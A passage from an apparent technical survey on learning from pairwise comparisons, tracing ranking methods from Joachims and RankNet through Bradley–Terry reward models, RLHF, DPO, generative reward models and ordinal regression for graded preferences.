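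The second experiment used real documents from a medical collection of 348,566 documents and 106 queries. It used only the 107 documents judged for one query, about the effect on blood lipids of adding progesterone to oestrogen therapy. After training on 6 to 24 of these documents, the ranking method ordered the rest much better than the classifier did. The paper gives no regression result for this experiment, and one query is too few to show how the method would do on the other 105.

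### When the best classifier of pairs goes in a circle

Turning a ranking into pairs raises a problem, because the best possible classifier of pairs need not be transitive. Herbrich and colleagues mention this briefly and cite a proof in their own technical report.

Such a classifier predicts the item that wins more often in each pair. Suppose raters grade three documents, A, B and C, from 1 to 5. Document A always gets a 3. Document B gets a 2 from six raters in ten and a 5 from the rest. Document C gets a 4 from six raters in ten and a 1 from the rest. If the grades are independent, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes therefore predicts a cycle, while any score must go against the majority on at least one pair.

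Every grade in this example lies on a single scale, and no rater follows a circular rule. The cycle results from the lopsided distributions of the grades. Thurstone's model with normal errors could never produce it, because its choice probabilities always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. A stable cycle in majority choices therefore does not prove that anyone's preferences are circular.

When the majorities form a cycle, transitive predictions must contradict at least one of them. But Herbrich and colleagues point out that requiring transitivity reduces the number of classifiers to choose from, which generally makes it easier to learn from few examples. A search engine also has to show its results in some order, even when the majorities form a cycle.

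### Preferences from clicks

The 1999 method needed people to grade documents. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) replaced the grades with clicks, which search engines record at almost no cost.

Users can only click on links they see, and they rarely look far down the list, so a click does not show that a page is good. Joachims cites an earlier test of three ranking methods on about 1,400 queries each. People judged the methods substantially different in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three. Users apparently clicked on the most promising links they saw, however good or bad these were.

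Clicks can still show relative preferences. If a user reads from the top and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, she has probably seen links 2, 4, 5 and 6 and passed over them. Joachims infers that she prefers link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to all four of the links she passed over. He infers no preference between links 1 and 3, since she clicked on both.

He then looks for weights that satisfy as many of these preferences as possible. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Minimizing the total slack is much easier, because a search can't get stuck in a false optimum. Every misordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the total slack is at least the number of misordered pairs.

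This substitution brings an assumption about noise into the order view, because penalizing errors in proportion to their size assumes that large errors are rare. A preference that the score contradicts by 3 has a slack of 4, as much as four preferences on which the score is tied. If a few users click erratically, the method may violate several reasonable preferences to reduce the slack on theirs.

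Joachims built a search engine called Striver, which merged the results of five others. He first trained it on 112 of his own queries. On queries not used for training, its learned ranking violated only about 10 per cent of the preferences, far fewer than Google or MSNSearch did. But this comparison favours the learned ranking, because preferences inferred from clicks always put a lower link above a higher one, so reversing the displayed list would satisfy all of them. Partly to keep the learned ranking close to the original ones, Joachims added artificial constraints that put each clicked page above 50 random others.

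The online test is better evidence. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches. After training on 260 of their queries, Striver mixed the learned ranking with a rival's in a single list, without showing which ranking had supplied each link. Users clicked on more links from the learned ranking in 29 queries, more from Google in 13, and equally many from each or none in 46. Against MSNSearch the result was 18 to 4. The learned ranking could use Google's own results as features, and one of its largest weights was for pages in Google's top ten. But it also beat a simple merger of the five engines by 21 to 9, so combining them doesn't explain the whole gain. The group was small and had similar interests, which Joachims presents as a reason to fit rankings to particular groups.

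### RankNet and the return of the logistic curve

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft (2005) trained a neural network on pairs and called the system RankNet. The network scores one document at a time, because judging every pair of results would be too slow. With 1,000 results there are 499,500 pairs. They also dropped the learned thresholds between ranks, since a search engine only needs an order.

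During training, the network scores both documents in a pair, and the program adjusts the network's weights according to the difference between the two scores. On artificial data whose hidden score came from another neural network, a two-layer network ordered 97.7 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 90.1 per cent for a linear score. When the hidden score came from a random polynomial, the two did about equally well, at 69.3 and 69.0 per cent.

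The larger change was in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Slack amounts to a *hinge loss*, which is 1 minus the preferred item's lead, or zero if the lead is more than 1. RankNet came out of the work on order constraints, but it uses the *logistic loss*, ln(1 + e^(−lead)). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the rater's choice, so minimizing it maximizes that model's likelihood.

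For a single pair, the two losses are as follows.

| Lead of the preferred item | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 4 | 3.05 |

When the scores put a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, both losses grow by about 1 for each further point of difference, so one mistaken answer has only a limited effect on the weights. Burges and colleagues expected this to make the logistic loss more robust to noisy labels than a loss that grows with the square of the error.

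The hinge loss is zero once the preferred item's score leads by 1, while the logistic loss keeps falling as the lead grows. If raters split two to one over a pair, the logistic loss is smallest when the majority's choice leads by 0.69, and if they split 99 to one, by 4.60. The hinge loss is smallest at a lead of 1 in both cases. A hinge score can therefore predict which item most raters will prefer, but not how large that majority will be.

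RankNet can also learn from a target probability, such as the share of several raters who preferred A. A target of one half pulls the two scores together, so it can represent a tie. Burges and colleagues describe one test of this, on the polynomial data, in which training on ties made little difference. RankNet also allows training pairs that form a cycle.

### Robots that learn from ranked behaviour

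Support-vector ranking reached reinforcement learning through robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train swarms of small robots. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do. She then can't write a reward or demonstrate the right behaviour, but she can still compare attempts.

The score needed features that nobody could supply by hand, so Akrour and colleagues had the robot record its sensor readings and motor commands, and grouped similar moments into states. The feature vector of an attempt was the share of time the robot spent in each state. Support-vector ranking learned a weight for each state from the expert's ranking of the attempts. The robot then searched for behaviour with a high score, showed its best candidate to the expert, and repeated the process. Akrour and colleagues tested the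 method on one robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

A state that no attempt has reached has a weight of zero, so the learned score does not increase when an attempt discovers it. The 2011 method compensated by adding a bonus for behaviour unlike earlier attempts. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) instead solves the margin problem twice for each candidate, once as if the expert had preferred it to the best attempt so far and once as if she had not. It then shows her the candidate with the highest expected benefit over the two answers.

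Akrour and colleagues tried this on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug. After 15 attempts, their method did as well on both as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only about seven rounds for the car and two for the drug, but it started with a good demonstration, while their method used only one answer per attempt. A program gave the answers by applying a fixed rule, such as preferring the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The results show how few answers may be enough, but not how the method copes with a person's mistakes.

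Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's preferences are likely to be noisy. They reason that some set of weights will satisfy every comparison, because there are always far fewer comparisons than features. This makes the problem solvable, but with enough features the method can usually fit a mistaken answer as easily as a correct one, leaving no slack to reveal the mistake.

### Does a reward need more than order?

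Sun and colleagues have revived the order view for language models. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call *order consistency*. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would do equally well, even if it implied the wrong preference probabilities. They assume no particular noise curve, only that raters are more likely to be right when the true difference in reward is larger. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry both meet this condition.

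They also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the raters will mostly agree with the true order. The theorem has limited use because it requires the model to disagree with raters on fewer than 15 per cent of comparisons. If the raters are wrong 30 per cent of the time, no model can agree with more than 70 per cent of their new answers, so the theorem doesn't apply.

If only the order matters, an even simpler method may work. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two separate examples, a winning response and a losing one, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The reward is the log-odds that a response is a winner. In the previous section, summaries A, B and C had strengths of 4, 2 and 1. If each is compared equally often with the other two, they win 73, 50 and 27 per cent of their comparisons. Their log-odds are 1.01, 0 and −1.01, which is the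 right order, although the gaps are wider than the Bradley–Terry gaps of 0.69. The method depends on fair matching because each training example leaves out the opposing response. A summary compared only with weak ones would therefore get too high a reward.

To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as simulated raters and added errors so that between 5 and 38 per cent of the labels were wrong. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and measured the quality of that response by the simulated rater's score, without the added errors.

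The classifiers did better overall, and their advantage held for training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. It did worse with noisier labels even though the added errors followed the logistic curve it assumes, so a correct noise model evidently doesn't guarantee the best reward model. The simulated raters all shared one score, so a true order always existed, and the experiments can't show how either method would fare with people who disagree about what is good.

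Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes errors more likely, while responses to different prompts tend to differ more. Reward models trained on the mixed pairs did better, especially when responses to the same prompt were nearly equal. Joachims, by contrast, compared pages only within a query, because a ranking need not be consistent between queries. A simulated rater can compare a poem with a tax calculation because it scores both, but these experiments don't show whether a person could do so reliably.

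Order is also enough for choosing the best of 500 responses, because any increasing transformation of the reward leaves the same response on top. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as this one and contextual bandits, where a system makes one choice per prompt and receives a reward for it.

Reinforcement learning usually works with average rewards, which depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one way of answering always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 or 3 with equal chances. The second has the higher average, 1.5. Taking the square root of every reward preserves their order but lowers the second average to 0.87, so training now favours the first way. Akrour and colleagues already relied on such averages when they rated a robot's policy by its expected score over many attempts.

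Even when each response has a fixed reward, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the size of the gap between rewards matter. Suppose a language model initially gives two responses equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best trade-off is to give the better response 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards are 3 and 0, the figure rises to 95 per cent. A developer can correct a change in the overall scale of the rewards by adjusting the penalty's weight, but no single adjustment can correct gaps that are too wide for some pairs and too narrow for others.

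The Bradley–Terry model does give the gaps a definite size, but it measures them relative to the noise in raters' choices, not by how much the difference matters. If 99 of 100 raters prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, the gap is 4.6. If raters split two to one between two responses because they disagree about whether one gives dangerous medical advice, the gap is 0.69.

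## How the pairwise model became the standard way to train reward models

By 2017, researchers could learn a reward from comparisons with either the margin constraints that Akrour and colleagues had tried on robots or the older Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues chose the formula, and most later work on language models kept it. Sun and colleagues point out that neither Christiano's team nor the best-known papers that followed spelled out what the formula assumes about raters. The formula became the standard because the systems trained with it worked, and because each team reused most of the previous team's method.

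### A reward for every moment of a clip

A simulated robot acts many times a second, and its training algorithm needs a reward for each moment. No rater could supply all those rewards, but she can watch two clips and pick the one she prefers. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to assign a number to what the robot observes and does at each moment. They used the sum of these numbers over a clip as the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose each clip has three moments, and the network returns 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first clip and 0, 0 and 1 for the second. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 73 per cent. Using an unweighted sum assumes that the rater doesn't care when in a clip something good happens.

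Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a clear choice is the same as RankNet's logistic loss. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a win for each clip and moves the two sums closer together. Pairs marked "can't compare" are left out of the data.

A single comparison doesn't show which moment of a clip decided the rater's choice. Only over many comparisons do the moments that repeatedly appear in preferred clips end up with higher rewards. Comparing single frames would avoid this ambiguity, but on the robot tasks it took many more comparisons to get the same results. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

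### Allowing for mistakes

A single network trained on a few hundred comparisons may fit the quirks of the sample. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three networks, each on a random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalized outputs. Each resample leaves out about 37 per cent of the comparisons, which they used to check for overfitting. They also used the networks to choose which pairs to show raters, taking the pairs on which the networks disagreed most from a pool ten times larger than they needed. They call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

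Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the researchers rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the robot. The zero point matters more here than in a taste test. Adding 1 to the reward at every moment doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but if falling over ended an episode, the extra reward would encourage the robot to prolong the episode. The researchers had removed such early endings, though their reason was that an ending gives the robot information about the task without any help from a rater.

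Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. They reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. This chance is called the *lapse rate*. The predicted probability becomes 0.05 plus 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry value, so it stays between 5 and 95 per cent.

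### Seven hundred answers about robots

The main test used eight simulated robotics tasks whose true rewards the researchers knew but hid from the learner. Raters, mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, answered 700 queries per task. For comparison, a program answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers also trained robots directly on the true reward.

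With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although it was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, it did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, however, human answers did clearly better. Christiano and colleagues had asked raters to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently helped it learn.

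The human results come from a single run per task, compared with five for the others, and one of the researchers answered the queries on two of the eight tasks. The program never made a mistake in its answers, so neither the Bradley–Terry curve nor the 10 per cent lapse rate described it accurately, yet the method still worked. This is good evidence that the formula is useful for learning a reward, but weak evidence that it describes people.

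Seven Atari games proved harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than agents trained with the same learning algorithm on the true reward, since raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. Five hours of labelling would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing for one run about $25, so further savings on human time no longer mattered much.

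### One score for a whole response

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a language model that had already learned to write summaries and added a *linear head*, the small component that outputs the score. The resulting reward model scores a summary as a whole, so there is no sum over moments. For each comparison, the loss is

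−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This is the loss that RankNet used on search results, and Stiennon and colleagues credit earlier work on learning to rank. It has no lapse rate.

The lower the chance the model gave to the preferred summary, the larger the correction. If that chance was 88 per cent, the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.12, and if it was 12 per cent, the strength is 0.88. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore have little effect.

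Both summaries in a pair describe the same post, so adding 5 to the score of every summary of one post changes no prediction. Each post now has its own undetermined zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the summaries written by the posts' authors averaged zero, but a single shift can't determine thousands of zero points. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 2, no rater has said that the first is better.

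Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the difference is due to length, because the models trained on the reward wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowers their results by about 5 percentage points, but even then raters preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the reward about 65 per cent of the time.

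### Ranking several responses at once

To collect comparisons faster for OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step and averaged the losses. This way, the model has to process each response only once, and a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6.

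A rater who compared nine responses one pair at a time could answer the 36 questions in about 69 billion ways, of which only 362,880 contain no cycle. If she ranks the responses instead, she can't produce a cycle, so the ranking can't show whether she would have contradicted herself. The averaged loss also treats the 36 pairs from a ranking as independent. The Plackett–Luce model would instead give the probability of the whole ranking, and Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early open model, used a loss based on it.

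Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by the raters who had supplied their training data, which is about how often those raters agreed with each other.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as the derivation in Raheja and Pochhi's *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows.

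Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty has a weight, β. The best trade-off gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

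r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(other)/π₀(other)) )

Every quantity in this loss is a probability that the trained model or the starting model gives to a response, so a developer can train the model on it directly. The cancellation works because raters compare responses to the same prompt, which is also why each Reddit post had its own zero point.

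In DPO, the language model also serves as the reward model. A response's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the same penalty. In the previous section's example, where the starting model gave two responses equally often and their rewards were 1 apart, a β of 1 led the model to give the better response 73 per cent of the time, as often as raters would choose it. With a β of 0.1, the model would give it about 22,000 times as often as the other. In both methods, a small β makes the model almost always give a response that only a moderate majority of raters prefer.

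DPO also has the problem of undefeated winners. If raters have compared a pair only once, the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart indefinitely. Raheja and Pochhi add that the penalty built into DPO holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the model before that point, which makes overfitting easier. One alternative, identity preference optimization, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed lead for the preferred response. Another, SLiC-HF, uses the hinge loss from support-vector ranking.

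Basic DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset, while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones for the reward model to score. Raheja and Pochhi cite findings that reinforcement learning does better than DPO when the comparisons are not diverse.

### One comparison per response

The leaderboard of 130 chatbots can estimate each score from thousands of contests, but a reward model's training data usually includes each response only once, so the model has to score responses using features they share. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to the statistician Springall, who in 1973 made the score a weighted sum of known features. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5, a new summary with 3 for accuracy and 2 for brevity scores 4 before anyone has compared it with another. Sports analysts use the same idea to predict how a new team will do from its line-up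 or its funding. Fitting the model then becomes logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features, the same difference that support-vector ranking uses. In a reward model, a neural network produces the features, so people don't have to specify them.

They also prove that a network fitted this way will eventually predict preference probabilities correctly if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the features. The guarantee becomes very weak when there are many features. With 100 features, and both smoothness constants in the theorem set to 1, halving the guaranteed error takes roughly two million billion times as many comparisons. Reward models evidently learn much faster than that, presumably because a pretrained language model already represents text in a way that makes a few differences easy to detect. The theorem doesn't account for that advantage, so the case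 for the method is still mostly empirical.

Sharing features also spreads mistakes. In the classical model, a wrong answer about one item mainly affects the scores of that item and its opponents. In a reward model, it shifts the weights, which changes the scores of all responses with similar features. For instance, if raters often pick the better-formatted response, the reward model may give higher scores to all well-formatted responses.

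*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports how several reward models did on a benchmark that varies the style of the two responses separately from their content. An earlier model from the same company, with 27 billion parameters, picked the better response in 89 per cent of the easy pairs, where style favours that response, but in 42 per cent of the hard pairs, where style favours the worse one. The second result is below chance.

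### What developers use now

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still calls the Bradley–Terry reward model the most common kind. Many teams have modified its loss, for example by adding a margin for strong preferences, but none of the changes has become standard. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on one language model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, and found that all the versions with modified losses scored lower on average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

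They focused on the data. They collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, curated 26 million of them and trained eight reward models using only the Bradley–Terry loss. In the first stage, people verified a small set of comparisons using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that people had verified. The team trained a reward model on the larger set, tested it on the verified set, and looked for new comparisons like those it had got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million comparisons.

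The second stage was automated. If the prediction of the best reward model so far matched a comparison's existing label, the label could be kept; otherwise, language models determined the label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons, provided another filter.

The best of the eight, an experimental model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks. It was trained on the curated comparisons and some of the discarded ones, with the discarded ones' labels reversed. The best model trained only on the curated comparisons, also with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8, and the best earlier open model, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8. Curation seems to explain much of the gain, since adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to an early version brought no improvement. In a smaller test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved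 the average by 0.4 points, while raters with guidelines and tools improved it by 3.2. Several of the benchmarks test correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so part of that difference probably comes from better fact-checking rather than better judgments of taste.

Curation of this kind also changes what the scores mean. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap in score between two responses from how often raters disagree about them. A filter that removes or relabels raters' choices to which a reward model assigns a low probability also removes much of that disagreement. The resulting scores may rank responses better, but a gap of 1 no longer means 73 per cent of people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

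The pairwise loss has lost ground to *generative reward models*, which are language models that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now usually train them by reinforcement learning. The model judges each pair several times and receives a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and 0 for each that doesn't. It still learns from comparisons, but it doesn't give each response a score or use a logistic curve.

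With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck. Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare the critiques behind correct verdicts with critiques written by people. It found flaws in 26 per cent of the critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong general-purpose models, and in 44 per cent of those from one small specialized model. Its judgements were right about 92 per cent of the time on a hand-labelled sample of 49 critiques, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. To reduce flawed critiques, the researchers add a reward for critiques that make the same main points as a person's. Because human-written critiques are expensive, they train another model to predict that reward as a single number.

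The sources disagree about which kind of reward model is better. Wang and colleagues describe generative models as more accurate and more robust, whereas Lambert says they tend to trail on benchmarks for reward models. Liu and colleagues' results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, suggest that it depends on the task. The best reasoning model they tested, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting, averaged 86.2, compared with 80.0 for their best Bradley–Terry model trained only on the curated comparisons. The reasoning model was far ahead on coding (100 to 78.6) and reasoning (89.8 to 75.5), where a judge can work through the problem before choosing. The Bradley–Terry model led on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) and was slightly ahead on mathematics.

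A generative model that only names the better of two responses can pick A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who needs one reward for each response then has to decide how to handle the cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so its rankings can't contain a cycle, even if the raters' comparisons did.

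## Comparisons with degrees: ordinal regression

Raters can usually say how much better one response is, as well as which one they prefer. Meta's raters could mark their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 81 per cent of the pairs in the top grade, then 68, 61 and 55 per cent in the grades below. Agreement in the bottom grade was close to chance, yet the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gives those pairs the same weight as the clearest ones.

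*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team merged the top two of its four grades and discarded all pairs in the other two. *Ordinal regression* is the standard statistical way to keep the grades. It assumes that the grades are ordered, but not that the steps between them are equal.

### Cutting a score at thresholds

The statistician Peter McCullagh set out the usual model in 1980. Applied to comparisons, it says that a rater perceives a difference between two responses, equal to the difference s in their scores plus a random error. Thresholds divide the possible differences into categories, and she reports the category that her perceived difference falls into. If the error has a logistic distribution, which is what one gets by subtracting one Gumbel error from another, then

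P(category k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − s)

where ζ_k is the upper threshold of category k and σ is the logistic function. The probability of a single category is the difference between two such values. Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and response A scores 1 more than response B.

| Rater's answer about A | Perceived difference | This answer or a lower one | This answer |
|---|---|---|---|
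| Much worse | below −2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Slightly worse | −2 to −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Much better | above 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Statisticians call this a *cumulative link model* because the link function applies to the running total in the third column. It reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there is a single threshold at zero. Normal errors make it a graded version of Thurstone's Case V.

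The model's main restriction is that one number, s, changes the odds of passing every threshold by the same factor. Raising s by 1 multiplies them all by 2.72. The advantage of this restriction is that the scores don't depend on how finely the scale is divided. A developer who merges "slightly better" with "much better" loses precision, but the other thresholds and the scores keep their meaning.

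A middle grade also limits how large the gap between two scores gets, whereas a win in the Bradley–Terry model can only push the scores further apart. "Slightly better" is most probable when the gap s is 1.25, halfway between the grade's two thresholds, and its probability falls to 4 per cent at s = 5.

Support-vector methods can also use thresholds. Herbrich and colleagues had turned graded documents into pairs, so the number of training examples grew with the square of the number of documents. Shashua and Levin, in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, kept the grades and learned a weighted sum of features together with the thresholds that divide it into grades, with a margin on either side of each threshold. They predicted people's film ratings on a six-step scale with an average error of about 0.7 steps, compared with 1.25 for an earlier method that learned thresholds without margins.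 They could not run the pairwise method on this dataset because there were too many pairs.

### What a grade is worth

If the model is right and the thresholds above are known, one graded answer replaces 1.3 plain better-or-worse answers when the two responses are equally good, and 4.4 when their scores are 3 apart. Plain answers give little information about large gaps because almost all of them favour the same response. At a gap of 3, raters choose the better response 95 per cent of the time, and it takes many answers to distinguish this from 98 per cent.

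Grades can also show how much a difference matters. The Bradley–Terry model gave a gap of 4.6 for the 99-to-1 vote against a spelling mistake and only 0.69 for the two-to-one split over dangerous medical advice. Now suppose everyone in the spelling case says "slightly" and everyone in the medical case says "much". With the same thresholds as before, the best-fitting gaps are 1.23 for the spelling case and 2.03 for the medical case.

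The spelling case fits the model badly, though. With these thresholds, no value of s gives "slightly better" a probability above 36 per cent, but 99 per cent of raters chose it. To reach 99 per cent, the band for "slightly better" would have to be more than 10 units wide instead of 1.5. Because the model uses the same amount of noise for every pair, it poorly represents a difference that is both small and obvious.

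### Ties

In 1967, Rao and Kupper added ties to the Bradley–Terry model by supposing that a rater states a preference only if the perceived difference is large enough. If the strengths of A and B are π_A and π_B, then

P(A preferred) = π_A / (π_A + λπ_B)

The formula for B is the same with the letters exchanged, and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie. The constant λ is at least 1, and when λ = 1 a tie has probability zero. This is the cumulative model with three categories and thresholds at ±ln λ, published 13 years before McCullagh's paper. The thresholds of ±0.5 correspond to a λ of about 1.65.

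Davidson proposed a different formula in 1970, in which the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are proportional to π_A, π_B and ν√(π_Aπ_B). The constant ν sets how common ties are. If both models predict ties in 24 per cent of comparisons between equal items, then for items whose scores are 4 apart, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties 2 per cent of the time and Davidson's 8 per cent.

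The choice between these models matters if ties are discarded. Under Davidson's model, the remaining answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the same strengths, but under Rao and Kupper's they exaggerate the gap in strength. With λ = 1.65 and a true gap of 1, the odds among the remaining answers are 3.4 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them gives an estimated gap of 1.23.

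Liu and colleagues consider Rao and Kupper's model unsuitable for reward models. They object that it adds a threshold someone has to tune, that five grades would need more thresholds, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict how often people will be undecided. The first two objections are much weaker if the thresholds are learned in training.

Some developers don't let raters declare a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered three grades of preference in each direction and no "equal" option, to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look for small differences. Raters could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid.

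### Margins, weights and soft labels

Most teams that use grades have changed the Bradley–Terry loss instead of fitting a cumulative model. Three changes are common. In the formulas below, *lead* is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

*Llama 2* subtracts a margin m that grows with the grade:

−log σ(lead − m)

One set of margins that Meta tried was 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". A lead of 2 on a "significantly better" pair then has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 without a margin, so training keeps widening the lead. In this loss, σ(lead − m) is exactly the cumulative model's probability of the rater's grade or a higher one, with thresholds fixed by hand at the margins. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the loss isn't based on a model of how people assign grades. The loss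 doesn't penalise leads for being too large, so a lead of 10 on a "slightly better" pair has a loss near zero. This may help explain why *Llama 2* reports that margins pushed scores towards the extremes.

The second method, from Wang and colleagues, multiplies the loss by the grade:

−m log σ(lead)

Here m is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times.

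*Soft labels* replace each grade with a probability p that the preferred response is really the better one:

−p log σ(lead) − (1 − p) log σ(−lead)

RankNet's target probabilities worked the same way. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four grades. The loss is smallest at score leads of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so each grade has a finite target lead.

The methods can rank two responses differently, for example when two raters call A slightly better than B and a third calls A much worse.

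| Method | A's lead at the smallest loss |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring grades | 0.69 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 1.03 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | −0.41 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2 | 0.16 |

The weighted loss lets one emphatic rater outvote two mild ones. Under the margin loss, the emphatic rater gains little from her emphasis, because the gradient from any single answer has a magnitude of at most 1. Soft labels and thresholds give the responses nearly equal scores. A developer who chooses among these losses is also deciding, perhaps unknowingly, how much a strong opinion should count.

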